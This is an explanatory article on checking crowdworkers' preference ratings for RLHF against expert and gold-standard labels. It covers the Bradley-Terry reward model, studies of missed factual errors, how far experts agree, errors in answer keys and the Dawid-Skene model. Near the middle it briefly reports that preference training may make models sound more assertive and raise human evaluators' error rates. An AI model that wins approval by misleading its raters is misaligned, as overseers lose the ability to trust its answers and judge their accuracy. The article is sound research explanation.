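# Calibrating lay preference ratings against expert and gold-standard correctness labels

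## What are lay preference ratings, and what can they be checked against?

A lay preference rating is a judgment of which of two answers to a question is better, made by someone with no expertise in the subject. Companies that build AI assistants gather many such ratings from paid crowdworkers and ordinary users, and train the assistants to produce more of what people preferred. Calibrating the ratings means comparing them with something more trustworthy, such as a specialist's verdict or an answer key, and then adjusting how much each rating counts. Developers need the comparison because preferring an answer takes much less knowledge than checking it. Someone with no medical training can tell which of two answers about a drug is easier to read without knowing which one gives the right dose.

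The training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, version of September 2026) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect people's preferences and use them to fit a reward model, a separate model that scores answers. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers earn high scores. Developers now also train on examples of good answers and, where a program can check the result, on verified correctness. Lambert describes the preference stage as largely about style. But each vote applies to a whole answer, so a vote for its style or its facts is in effect a vote for both.

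### How people compare answers

The basic unit of preference data is a pair of answers to one prompt (the user's question or request), with a record of which one a rater preferred. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI collected these pairs for InstructGPT, an early assistant. The researchers hired about 40 contractors and showed them four to nine answers at a time to rank. A ranking of $K$ answers yields $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so four answers give 6 pairs and nine give 36. The reward model's training set covered about 33,000 prompts. When helpfulness conflicted with other goals, the researchers prioritized helpfulness in the training data and put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations. A contractor who ranked a useful but slightly inaccurate answer at the top may therefore have followed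 instructions.

Projects collect preference ratings in different ways. Some ask for a score from 1 to 5 on each answer and take the difference. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes a more careful process for comparing long research reports, with 16 raters and at least three for each pair. Raters must choose one report, without ties, and write a short reason for their choice. The majority vote decides the result. The guidelines suggest spending 10 to 15 minutes per pair, and the project flags and resamples any pair that took a rater under three minutes.

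Suppose someone asks an assistant which planet has the most known moons. One answer is a single sentence, "Probably Saturn, though the count keeps changing." The other names Jupiter with complete confidence and gives three paragraphs of detail about Ganymede and Europa. Saturn is correct. *Six Moons of Saturn* (Bonnell, Chirenti and colleagues, 2026), a NASA page, lists 293 confirmed moons for Saturn and 115 for Jupiter as of June 2026.

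A rater who learned the planets at school before 2019 has a good reason to believe, wrongly, that Jupiter has the most moons, and so do many other raters of the same age. Jupiter held the record until 2019, when 20 new moons took Saturn to 82 against Jupiter's 79 (Science News, *With 20 new moons, Saturn now has the most*). Jupiter regained the lead in February 2023 with 92 moons (Astronomy, *Jupiter now has 92 moons, surpassing Saturn for record*, 2023), but Saturn was ahead again by that May (Wicho, *Saturno supera las 100 lunas catalogadas*, 2023).

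### From choices to a reward model

To turn choices into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model. If answers $A$ and $B$ have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a rater prefers $A$ is

$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

The predicted chance that a rater chooses an answer depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. The formula can also be used to estimate the lead from raters' choices. If 70 of 100 raters choose the Jupiter answer, its best-fitting lead is $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85.

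The reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a score $r$. Training minimises the loss $-\log\sigma(r_w-r_l)$ over all the pairs, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function on the right of the formula above, $r_w$ is the score of the answer the rater chose and $r_l$ is the score of the other one. If the network currently scores Saturn 0.8 higher than Jupiter, the implied chance that a rater picks Saturn is 69%. A vote for Saturn then adds 0.37 to the loss, and a vote for Jupiter adds 1.17. The Jupiter vote changes the scores more because it had a lower predicted probability. The loss is calculated from the scores and the votes, without checking how many moons either planet has.

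Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) set out the formula's assumptions about raters in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. Every answer has a true, fixed value, and each rater sees that value plus a personal bias and picks whichever answer looks better. The difference between a rater's biases towards the two answers follows a standard logistic distribution, which is symmetrical around zero, so across raters the biases favour neither answer. This last assumption is the main concern here. Suppose the Saturn answer deserves a lead of 1, but outdated schooling and a taste for confident prose shift the typical rater 1.85 towards Jupiter. The fitted scores will put Jupiter 0.85 ahead, and the model will still appear to fit the ratings well.

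Sun and colleagues also point out that reward modelling has few comparisons per answer. On a public leaderboard that ranks chatbots by the same formula, 130 models shared more than 1.7 million comparisons, over 26,000 each on average. In reward modelling, an answer is commonly compared with only one other answer, once. The network can only score it through features it shares with other answers, so votes for length or confidence on thousands of unrelated questions also affect the score of the Jupiter answer.

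*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, a method that trains the assistant on the preference pairs themselves, without a separate reward model. Training raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. DPO scores an answer by how much more probable it has become than it was under the starting model. It keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption, so a mistaken vote still harms training.

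### Agreement, expert labels and gold labels

The easiest check on a rating is whether other raters agree with it. Ouyang and colleagues report that their contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, but this figure alone doesn't show how often they were right. Suppose every pair had one correct choice, and two raters were each right with probability $p$, independently. They would agree with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$, which equals 0.726 when $p$ is about 0.84 or about 0.16. Choosing between those values requires assuming that raters are right more often than not, which may be false on a question like the one about moons. Rafailov and colleagues remark that developers may want a language model to have information about a misconception that half of all people hold, but certainly not to assert it half the time. Agreement among raters doesn't show which common beliefs a model should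 avoid asserting.

An expert label is a judgment of correctness by someone qualified in the subject. Expert labels cost far more than lay ratings, and studies need to measure, rather than assume, how much better experts are at catching factual errors. Expertise is also narrower than it looks. For example, an astronomer who specializes in the interiors of stars may not have checked a planet's moon count in years.

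A gold label is one that everyone involved has agreed to treat as correct when checking other labels. It can come from an answer key, a verified source or experts who have agreed on a verdict. For the moons example, the natural source is NASA's count. Gold labels can also go out of date. A key written in March 2023 would have listed Jupiter as the correct answer, and two months later, raters who gave the updated answer would have been marked wrong.

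### Measuring, correcting and weighting

"Calibrating" can refer to several different tasks, one of which is measuring a rater's accuracy. If a rater answers 35 of 50 gold-labeled questions correctly, their estimated accuracy is 70%, with a 95% margin of error of about 13 percentage points. The Dawid-Skene model is a statistical method that estimates accuracy from the ratings alone.

Rater reliabilities can also be used to correct labels. Suppose a rater with a reliability of 0.9 picks Saturn, and two raters with reliabilities of 0.6 pick Jupiter. A majority vote records Jupiter. But if the three err independently and both answers were equally likely beforehand, the odds in favour of Saturn are $(0.9/0.1)$ divided by $(0.6/0.4)^2$, or 4 to 1, so the corrected label is Saturn.

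Weighting keeps the label but changes how much it counts in training, for instance by multiplying the loss on a doubtful pair by 0.2. This is gentler but weaker than correcting the label, because a vote for Jupiter at a fifth of its weight still pushes the reward model towards Jupiter.

(The guidelines in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics* also include a "calibration" step, but there the word means getting raters to read the criteria in the same way before they start. Nobody's accuracy comes into it.)

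### Why a rater picks the wrong answer

Three raters might vote for Jupiter for different reasons. The first was in a hurry and clicked on the longer text. The second read both answers carefully and remembered from school that Jupiter has the most moons. The third knew the answer was Saturn, but found a single hedged sentence too thin to be useful and thought the other answer was better written. Their votes look identical in the data. The first two raters made errors about correctness, one through inattention and the other through lack of knowledge. The third made no such error, and that vote becomes wrong only if someone later uses it as a label of which answer was true.

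That kind of vote is common. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two public datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which several people had judged each pair. Raters diverged on about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers then read through samples of these cases and recorded the causes, often more than one per case:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
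|---|---|---|
| How long or detailed the answer should be | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Factual or other errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that raters' individual leanings, rather than mistakes, influence more than 75% of disagreements. These estimates are rough, because they rest on 50 cases from each dataset and the three researchers who sorted the cases agreed only moderately well. The sample also contains only pairs on which raters disagreed. If every rater had voted for Jupiter, the pair would have counted as high agreement and not been inspected. The study is good evidence that much disagreement isn't error, but it provides little evidence of how often raters agree on a wrong answer.

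A rater's behaviour can partly distinguish these causes. Inattention shows up as very short response times or different choices when the same pair is repeated. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) recommend repeated and reworded items for this purpose in *Position*, which argues that many ratings reflect no genuine preference at all. They acknowledge that such checks miss differences in interpretation, since raters can each be consistent while taking "helpful" to mean informative, emotionally supportive or practical. The checks also miss a rater who consistently believes something false. In their experiments, removing the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Filtering raters therefore had a large effect, but harmfulness has no answer key, so the result doesn't show whether the new verdicts are better.

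A more direct remedy is to ask raters a different question. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) argues that ratings are more like survey answers than readings of a stable preference, and that the interface shapes them. If so, "which answer is more accurate?" and "which answer do you prefer?" measure different things, and a rater who knows the answer is Saturn has a reason to choose it only when asked about accuracy.

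### When a rating is evidence about a fact

All of this assumes that a rating can be right or wrong. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) explains when that holds by distinguishing three roles that raters might play. Under the extension model, raters try to judge as the system's designers would, and the designers can overrule any judgment they think is wrong. Under the evidence model, raters' judgments are independent evidence, either about a fact or about what a community believes. Under the authority model, raters have a say because they represent the public, much as a jury or a small legislature would, and their decision doesn't have to match any outside standard.

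Calibrating ratings against correctness belongs to the version of the evidence model that deals with facts. A rater's reliability is the probability that their label matches the true label, so it is defined only where a true label exists. Coyne places factual accuracy under this model, using the dose of a medicine as his example, and concludes that developers should choose raters for what they know. On this view, lay ratings are weak evidence, and the purpose of calibration is to estimate how weak.

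Real projects often mix the roles. Coyne classes InstructGPT as extension, since its researchers wrote that they were aligning the system to their own preferences, and they partly screened applicants by how often the applicants agreed with them. A score on that kind of test measures how closely an applicant agrees with the employer. Coyne treats testing against designers' gold labels as a mark of the extension model in general. That seems too broad, because some gold labels rest on a source outside the company, such as a NASA moon count. His own framework allows this exception, since he says that designers who want to track an objective standard should pick raters for their ability to track it.

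Methods that estimate rater reliability only make sense for questions with a correct answer. Whether an assistant should sound excited or neutral has no correct answer, so a rater who prefers the neutral tone when most others don't is neither reliable nor unreliable. An algorithm will still give that rater a reliability score, because it can count disagreements with the majority on tone as easily as on questions of fact. Weighting ratings by that score gives a minority taste less influence, as if it were an error.

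Offensiveness is an in-between case. Coyne holds that ratings can be right or wrong about what the community thinks, but that what the community thinks is a spread of opinion. Estimating it requires a representative sample and a record of the percentage on each side, and he advises against using either gold labels or agreement scores as checks. Even when a question has a factual answer, facts may not settle how an assistant should respond. Who won the 2020 US presidential election is a matter of fact, but Coyne thinks people with the standing to decide should determine whether an assistant takes a position on it or declines.

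His practical advice is to ask about accuracy, tone and offensiveness separately, each with its own raters and checks. For the moons pair, raters would judge which answer is correct in one question and which is better written in another. A rater's record on gold questions (items with known answers) is relevant only to the first. Separate questions cost more, and they leave open how to weigh style against accuracy. Coyne replies that a single overall preference already includes such a weighting, though nobody chose it.

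## How well do lay raters and experts detect factual errors?

Asking about accuracy in a separate question, as Coyne recommends, helps only if raters can recognize factual errors. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, tested this with crowdworkers recruited through Prolific, a website for paid studies. The workers were native English speakers with perfect approval records on earlier tasks. They missed most of the factual errors that the researchers found, and they missed more when the writing was more assertive.

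### Attentive raters who miss errors

The first experiment used 900 news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions. Four language models wrote most of them, and the rest were the human-written versions from the datasets. One group of crowdworkers checked each text for ten kinds of error, answering yes or no for each kind. A different group scored the overall quality of the same texts from 1 to 5, by whatever standards they thought important. The experiment produced 4,440 annotations, including quality checks.

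The researchers then fitted a regression that predicted the second group's scores from the errors the first group had marked. Refusing to answer lowered a text's score the most. Factual errors lowered it much less, as did inconsistencies, which are places where a text misrepresents material in the prompt. The regression can't show that people don't mind factual errors, because the people marking the errors were lay raters too. If they marked the wrong texts, the estimated penalty would shrink towards zero even if the second group cared a great deal about facts.

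Some evidence suggests that the marking was unreliable. The researchers collected five extra annotations for 200 pairs of texts and measured how much raters agreed beyond chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.94 for refusals and 0.64 for factual errors, the lowest of any type. Refusals are easy to recognize, whereas finding a factual error often means looking something up. Even 0.64 may overstate the raters' accuracy, since two people who overlook the same error count as agreeing.

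Inattention explains little of this. As a check, the researchers included texts that answered a different prompt, and raters scored these below the genuine answer over 97% of the time. But raters also marked the misplaced texts as factually wrong more often, even though a summary of the wrong article can be true and the researchers had told them to judge facts regardless of the request. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form a quick impression of a text and let it influence their answers to the detailed questions. If so, raters' factual-error marks partly reflect how good they think the answer is overall.

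### The effect of a confident tone

For the second experiment, the researchers varied the style of the writing. They gave the models a hidden instruction to answer cautiously, authoritatively, in simple words or in technical language, or gave no such instruction, and collected 7,200 annotations of 1,500 texts. A change of style might alter how many errors a text contains as well as how easy they are to see, so the researchers also checked 300 texts themselves. These are the rates of factual error, leaving out refusals:

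| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Researchers | Largest share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |
| Simple words | 5.1% | 25.0% | 20% |
| Technical language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 24% |

The last column divides the crowdworkers' rate by the researchers' rate. The result is the largest share of errors that crowdworkers could have caught, assuming they never marked a correct text as wrong. Crowdworkers judged the authoritative texts the most accurate, although about one in four contained a factual error.

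The researchers checked 300 texts, about 60 per row, so they found roughly 14 wrong texts among the authoritative ones and 6 among the cautious ones. Those numbers are too small to show that a confident tone produces more errors. The gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is much too wide to be chance, but some of it could come from the researchers having a stricter idea of what counts as an error. They also knew what the experiment was testing, and they concede that their ratings are not strictly unbiased.

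Lack of knowledge can't fully explain the missed errors. A rater can find an inconsistency in a news summary without knowing anything about the subject, because the prompt includes the article. Yet crowdworkers marked inconsistencies in only 5.0% of the texts written without a style instruction and 2.6% of the authoritative ones, while the researchers found them in 15.2% and 19.3%. One likely cause is lack of time. Raters earned £0.60 for checking a pair of texts, and median earnings were a little over £13 an hour, which works out at under three minutes to check two texts for seven kinds of error.

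Raters also tended to give higher quality scores to texts they found more assertive, with a correlation of 0.68. Hosking and colleagues offer preliminary evidence that training on human preferences makes models sound more assertive. Llama 2, which its developers had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same level of rated quality. The models also differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. Wen and colleagues (2024) found that human evaluators' error rates can rise after developers train a model on human approval.

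### Errors that need no looking up

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, planted cruder errors. They had GPT-4 write 12 versions of the answer to each of 40 questions that need no specialist knowledge, then corrected by hand any that didn't follow the instructions. Some versions were correct, and others contained one minor, several minor or several major factual errors. Others were accurate but had the spelling or grammar mistakes of someone learning English. Each version came in a long form of about 100 words and a short form of about 50. For a question about dealing with stress, the version with major errors included advice to drink ten cups of coffee a day, watch at least five hours of Netflix and try "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

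Twelve versions make 66 pairs. With 40 questions and both orders of presentation, that makes 5,280 comparisons, which 377 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged between them. Wu and Aji accepted only workers who had completed over 5,000 tasks with a success rate of at least 99%, and the page made them wait 20 seconds before answering. Another 20 people, whom Wu and Aji call experts, judged a sample of 200 comparisons. They were well-educated lay raters rather than specialists in the subjects of the questions, and they qualified by holding a master's degree from an English-speaking country.

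The study reports its results as Elo ratings, which come from chess and use the same logistic curve as the Bradley-Terry model on a different scale. If two versions have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the expected score of $A$ is

$$E_A=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

where a win counts as 1 and a tie as half. A lead of 400 points gives 91%. Putting the published ratings into this formula shows how well a correct answer should do against one with several major errors:

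| Correct answer against one with several major errors | Crowdworkers | Master's graduates | GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both long | 59% | 83% | 97% |
| Both short | 55% | 76% | 90% |
| Correct one short, wrong one long | 42% | 69% | 79% |

Crowdworkers barely preferred the correct answer when the lengths matched, and they preferred the wrong one when it was longer. GPT-4 had an unfair advantage as a judge because it had written the answers, but its scores show that the errors were detectable. Part of the crowdworkers' result comes from ties, which bring ratings closer together. Human judges declared ties more often than the language models did, so 55% can reflect indecision as well as mistaken choices. The figures for master's graduates are less certain than they look in the table, because each version appeared in only about 33 of their comparisons.

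The researchers then asked about accuracy, helpfulness and language separately, but this did almost nothing to remedy crowdworkers' mixed votes. On accuracy alone, crowdworkers rated the short correct answer 963 and the short answer with several major errors 955. This 8-point gap implies that the correct answer would score only 51% against the flawed one. The long correct answer was rated 1056, which is 93 points above the short correct answer, although it was only twice as long and neither contained an error.

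A rater can reject ten cups of coffee a day as a cure for stress without looking anything up. When workers missed errors like this, the cause seems more likely to be hurried reading than ignorance, even though they had excellent records.

Hosking and colleagues also cite Kabir and colleagues' 2023 study of programming questions, where the mistakes are more technical. People preferred ChatGPT's answers to human-written ones 39% of the time, and 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. These percentages don't by themselves show how often people preferred a wrong answer, because the ChatGPT answers they preferred could all have come from the 48% without errors.

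### Newer evidence

The model error rates in these experiments are long out of date, but later studies suggest that raters still have trouble detecting factual errors. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) concludes that fluent language and citations can hide factual mistakes from human evaluators, although it covers a limited set of prompts and calls for larger and more varied samples.

Lay raters don't always pay attention. For *Real-World Summarization* (2025), researchers spent almost £800 on crowdworkers, screened them beforehand, ran several pilots and offered a bonus for passing an attention check. Only 24% passed, although the researchers had designed the check to be simple and easy to see. They decided that crowdworkers were unsuitable for tasks that combine long texts with potentially subjective judgments. The gap between this result and the 97% in the earlier experiment suggests that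 attentiveness depends heavily on the task and the check, so one project's figure is a poor guide to attentiveness in another.

*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) examines a related skill, noticing when an assistant corrects a mistake. The researchers turned multiple-choice exam questions into false statements and presented them to seven language models, including GPT-5.5, while posing as a student who wanted help finding study material. They showed some of the replies to 300 crowdworkers who spoke English, German or Chinese. Each crowdworker rated the accuracy of five statements before and after reading a reply to each. To hide the study's purpose, the researchers asked participants to list search terms they would use from each reply.

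Even after a reply that plainly said the statement was false, only 46.7% of ratings from English speakers and 43.8% from German speakers called the statement inaccurate. When the reply only hinted at the problem, the figures fell to 28.7% and 28.6%. One reason may be the layout of the replies. In the researchers' wider collection, replies ran to about 47 lines, and the correction took up two or three. The pattern was different among Chinese speakers, whose ratings moved reliably in the right direction only after replies that first affirmed the statement and then hinted that it was wrong, which the researchers had not expected. This result may not hold up in a larger study, since each combination of language and reply type had an average of 25 people.

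These participants were looking for search terms, so the experiment shows what people notice in ordinary reading. They might have done better if told to check the statement. The experiment is therefore more relevant to ratings from users than to ratings from paid fact-checkers. For example, if a question has a false premise and only one of two answers corrects it, a user who misses the correction has little reason to prefer that answer, and may find the one that accepts the premise more helpful.

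### Instructions, time and search

Telling raters to check facts doesn't ensure that they detect errors. Hosking and colleagues found low detection rates in their second experiment even though they had told the people marking errors to use Wikipedia or Google. It is unclear how many did so, and the pay gave them a reason not to.

Their checklist may have had a different benefit. The overall scores from people who had marked errors tracked those errors more closely than the scores from the group that never saw the list. The researchers take this as a sign that thinking about errors makes raters give them more weight. But the same thing would happen if people tried to be consistent with their earlier answers. In either case, a checklist can only affect the weight of errors that a rater notices.

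The evidence on whether more time helps raters detect errors is indirect. Wu and Aji's 20-second delay was long enough to skim two 100-word answers but not to verify them. Their master's graduates took about two minutes per comparison and did much better, but they also differed from the crowdworkers in education and recruitment, so the extra time may not be the reason. A proper test would give similar raters the same answers and vary only the time they had.

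Search has more direct support. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CANDY*, asked people in China to judge whether news claims were true. There were 12 participants at each of four levels of education, divided among four conditions: working alone, with the search engine Baidu, with GPT-4o, or with a version of GPT-4o that could search the web. Half of the 140 claims dated from before November 2023, the limit of GPT-4o's training data. Accuracy on those older claims was:

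| Education | Alone | With search | With GPT-4o | With GPT-4o and search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary school | 58.3% | 68.7% | 79.3% | 81.0% |
| Middle school | 65.7% | 76.3% | 82.0% | 82.7% |
| Undergraduate | 71.7% | 82.3% | 84.7% | 86.7% |
| Master's student | 73.0% | 85.7% | 85.0% | 87.7% |

Search raised accuracy by 10 to 13 percentage points at every level of education on older claims, and by 7 to 11 points on claims from after November 2023. Undergraduates made over a third fewer mistakes on the older claims when they used search. Each cell is based on only about three people, so small differences between cells mean little. But search helped in all eight comparisons, so its benefit is hard to dismiss.

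The gain would probably be smaller for someone rating an assistant's answers. Participants knew they were checking facts, and each claim was only about a sentence long. The claims also came from Chinese fact-checking websites, so a search could lead to a page debunking the rumour, whereas an obscure mistake in an assistant's answer usually has no such page. Longer answers also give raters more chances to err. If an answer contains ten claims and a rater judges each one correctly with probability 0.823, independently, the chance of getting all ten right is $0.823^{10}$, or about 14%. At the unaided rate of 0.717, it's under 4%.

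GPT-4o helped the least educated participants most, though they may have mostly followed its advice. People with elementary schooling scored 79.3% with its help on the older claims, and GPT-4o scored 78% on its own. On newer claims, GPT-4o scored only 71%, and undergraduates did slightly better with ordinary search (79.7%) than with GPT-4o (78.7%). Raters who copy a language model also copy its mistakes, so preference raters who all use the same assistant could end up wrong about the same items.

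### How far experts agree

None of the studies above had subject experts and lay raters check the same answers against a known list of errors. The gap between crowdworkers and master's graduates shows that some lay raters are much better than others, but it doesn't measure what specialist knowledge adds. Disagreement among experts puts a rough upper limit on their accuracy, since two people who give opposite answers to a factual question can't both be right.

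Sachdeva, Song and colleagues (2024) recruited three people with degrees in each of seven fields. These experts chose between the most upvoted answer and one by GPT-4 for 698 questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, and highlighted any errors. One answer about nuclear weapons called uranium a fairly rare element, which an expert marked as false because uranium is fairly common. Most readers would have found this claim as plausible as the rest of the sentence, which said that bombs need a very rare form of uranium.

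The researchers measured agreement on preferences with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. It varied widely by field:

| Field | Agreement (alpha) |
|---|---|
| Law | 0.59 |
| Technology | 0.53 |
| History | 0.52 |
| Biology | 0.36 |
| Economics | 0.31 |
| Chemistry | 0.20 |
| Physics | 0.01 |

The physics figure doesn't show that physicists can't agree on physics. The researchers measured agreement on only about 15% of the questions, around 14 in physics, so a few different votes could have changed the result considerably. The experts were also choosing the answer they preferred, and two physicists might find the same mistakes but disagree about which explanation is clearer. Overall, the experts chose GPT-4's answer 81% of the time, and Sachdeva and colleagues think its fluent and persuasive style played a part. An expert's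 preference therefore shouldn't be treated as an expert label of correctness.

(The average alpha of 0.36 is lower than the 0.64 for crowdworkers marking factual errors in the 2023 experiment, but that doesn't show that experts agree less. The earlier study used a different measure, which tends to come out higher when one of the labels is rare, and few of its texts carried a factual-error mark.)

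There is far more data from medicine. HealthBench (2025) is a collection of health conversations in which physicians judged whether an AI system's answer met a written criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgments, made by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, and found that physicians split on 22.5% of the cases. In HealthBench's own report, physicians agreed 55% to 75% of the time, which is lower than this split rate implies, presumably because the report summarizes the judgments differently.

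Nearly all cases had two judges. If every case had a correct answer, each split would contain one wrong judgment, so the physicians' average error rate would be at least half of 22.5%, or about 11%. That minimum assumes they never made the same mistake on the same case. If they made mistakes independently and at equal rates, the error rate would be about 13%, by the same calculation as for InstructGPT's contractors. Shared mistakes would raise it further without producing splits.

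That calculation is too harsh on the physicians in one respect, because many of the criteria have no purely factual answer. Borgohain and Mariathas had three language models classify the criteria, and about 70% were labelled normative, meaning they concern what a good answer should do. The models agreed only moderately, so the percentage is approximate. Still, a good deal of the disagreement must be about standards rather than facts. Diagnosis is more like factual checking, and experts differ there too. The same paper cites a study in which pathologists reading breast biopsies agreed 75.3% of the time, and only 48% on borderline cases.

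The researchers also estimated that the criterion being judged accounted for 15.8% of the variation in labels and the physician's identity for just 2.4%. The remaining 81.8% came from the particular case, how the individual physician reacted to it, and chance. Few physicians were consistently strict or lenient, and removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians reduced the rate of disagreement by 0.06 percentage points.

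The 2.4% measures differences in how readily each physician said "met", not in how accurate they were. If two physicians each approved 77% of answers, this analysis would find no difference in leniency between them, even if one approved the right 77% and the other chose almost at random. The result is still a reason not to correct expert labels by adjusting for strictness alone. It also fits an older finding in medical education, which the paper cites, that a doctor's performance on one case is a poor guide to performance on the next.

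Matching physicians to their own specialties had no detectable effect on disagreement. The data didn't include individual physicians' specialties, so the researchers had to guess them from the cases each person judged, and they warn that they could have missed a real effect. Missing context or ambiguous wording multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55, which would raise a 20% chance of disagreement to about 39%. Genuine medical uncertainty made no measurable difference. Supplying a patient's age or current medicines may therefore increase agreement more than finding a more senior doctor, although unclear questions explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

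Experts also don't always give the same answer twice. For *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) asked experts to rescore business proposals after about three months. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, and the rest moved by a single point. The paper doesn't give the number of proposals, and these percentages would fit a sample as small as eight. The scores also covered matters of opinion such as innovativeness, and judgments of fact may be steadier. A project that relies on expert labels can measure its experts' consistency by having them label some items twice.

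### Mistakes in gold labels

Answer keys contain errors too. *Pushback in a Haystack* acknowledges that MMLU, a multiple-choice exam widely used to test language models, has wrong answers in its key. The false statements used in the paper came from a translated version of MMLU, which probably inherited some of those errors. The researchers also found poor translations, particularly in Hindi, and added quality checks to deal with them.

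The effect on a rater's measured accuracy is easy to calculate. Suppose each question has two possible answers, the rater is right with probability $p$ and the key is wrong with probability $e$, independently of the rater. The rater matches the key when both are right or both are wrong, so the measured accuracy is

$$m=p(1-e)+(1-p)e=e+p(1-2e)$$

Two raters with reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.7 would score 90% and 70% against a perfect answer key. If 5% of the key is wrong, they score 86% and 68%. If the key is the labels of a single expert who is wrong 13% of the time, they score about 80% and 65%. The better rater's score falls more, so the gap between them narrows from 20 points to about 15. If the key's error rate $e$ is known, a rater's reliability $p$ can be recovered from the measured score $m$ with $p=(m-e)/(1-2e)$.

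The correction fails when a rater shares a misconception with the person who wrote the key. Suppose a common misconception has made the key wrong on 10 of 100 questions. Rater A shares it and gets those 10 wrong, but gets 63 of the other 90 right. A's true accuracy is 63%, but A matches the key on 73 questions. Rater B doesn't share the misconception and is right on 70% of both groups of questions. B matches the key on 63 of the sound questions and on the 3 faulty ones that B gets wrong, for a total of 66. A therefore scores higher than B, although B is right more often. A specialist who answers all 100 correctly scores 90, and each of the 10 apparent mistakes is a reason to recheck the key.

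## How can raters' accuracy be estimated without an answer key?

Answer keys are expensive to make and sometimes wrong. When several people judge the same questions, their pattern of agreement provides evidence of how accurate each person is. Two raters aren't enough to estimate this. For example, an agreement rate of 58% is consistent with both raters being right 70% of the time, but also with one being right 90% of the time and the other 60%.

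A third rater makes the problem solvable. Suppose three people answer the same two-choice questions, rater $j$ is right with probability $p_j$ whichever answer is correct, and they err independently. Let $c_j=2p_j-1$, so that $c_j$ is 1 for someone who is always right, 0 for someone who tosses a coin and −1 for someone who is always wrong. If raters 1 and 2 agree at a rate of $a_{12}$, then $2a_{12}-1=c_1c_2$. Combining the three equations of this kind isolates one rater:

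$$c_1^2=\frac{(2a_{12}-1)(2a_{13}-1)}{2a_{23}-1}$$

If rater 1 agrees with each of two other raters 58% of the time, and those two agree with each other 52% of the time, then $c_1^2=0.16^2/0.04=0.64$. So $c_1$ is 0.8 or −0.8, and rater 1's accuracy is 0.9 or 0.1. If we assume rater 1 does better than chance, the accuracy is 0.9. The same calculation gives 0.6 for the other two. Bonald and Combes (2017) developed an estimation method that uses triplets of raters. The method needs at least three informative raters and a pool that is better than chance on average, according to *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift* (Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues, 2025).

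When some raters are close to guessing, small changes in their agreement rates can greatly change the estimate. If the two weaker raters had agreed on 51% of questions instead of 52%, the formula would have put $c_1^2$ at 1.28, above its maximum possible value of 1. Both raters would have to answer the same 62,000 or so questions to reduce the standard error of that 52% to 0.2 percentage points, and the formula's denominator would still be uncertain by about 10%.

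### The Dawid-Skene model

The standard method analyzes all the raters' answers together and allows each rater to make different kinds of mistakes. Dawid and Skene (1979) developed it in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* to estimate each clinician's error rates from medical records, where clinicians may record different answers for the same patient and nobody knows the patient's "true" response.

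The model treats the true label of each item as a hidden variable. Item $i$ has true label $k$ with probability $\pi_k$, the proportion of all items with that label. Each rater $j$ has a confusion matrix $\theta^{(j)}$, in which the entry $\theta^{(j)}_{kl}$ is the probability that the rater reports $l$ when the truth is $k$, so each row sums to 1.

A matrix can describe things that a single accuracy figure can't. In the experiment by Hosking and colleagues, crowdworkers caught at most 9% of the factual errors in authoritative-sounding texts. A rater with that record who never marked a correct text as wrong would have this matrix:

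| True label | Rater marks "error" | Rater marks "no error" |
|---|---|---|
| Error | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| No error | 0.00 | 1.00 |

About 24.6% of those texts contained an error, so this rater would be right 78% of the time overall while missing nearly every mistake. For preference pairs, the two labels could be "the first answer is correct" and "the second answer is correct". The matrix would then show a rater's habit of choosing the first answer.

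The model has many parameters to estimate. With $J$ raters and $K$ possible labels, *TrueLabel + Confusions* (2012) counts $(JK+1)(K-1)$ free parameters. For forty raters, that is 81 parameters when they choose between two answers and 804 when they give scores from 1 to 5. *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (2013) points out that the model also ignores the order of the scores, so it does not assume that raters are more likely to confuse a 4 with a 5 than a 1 with a 5.

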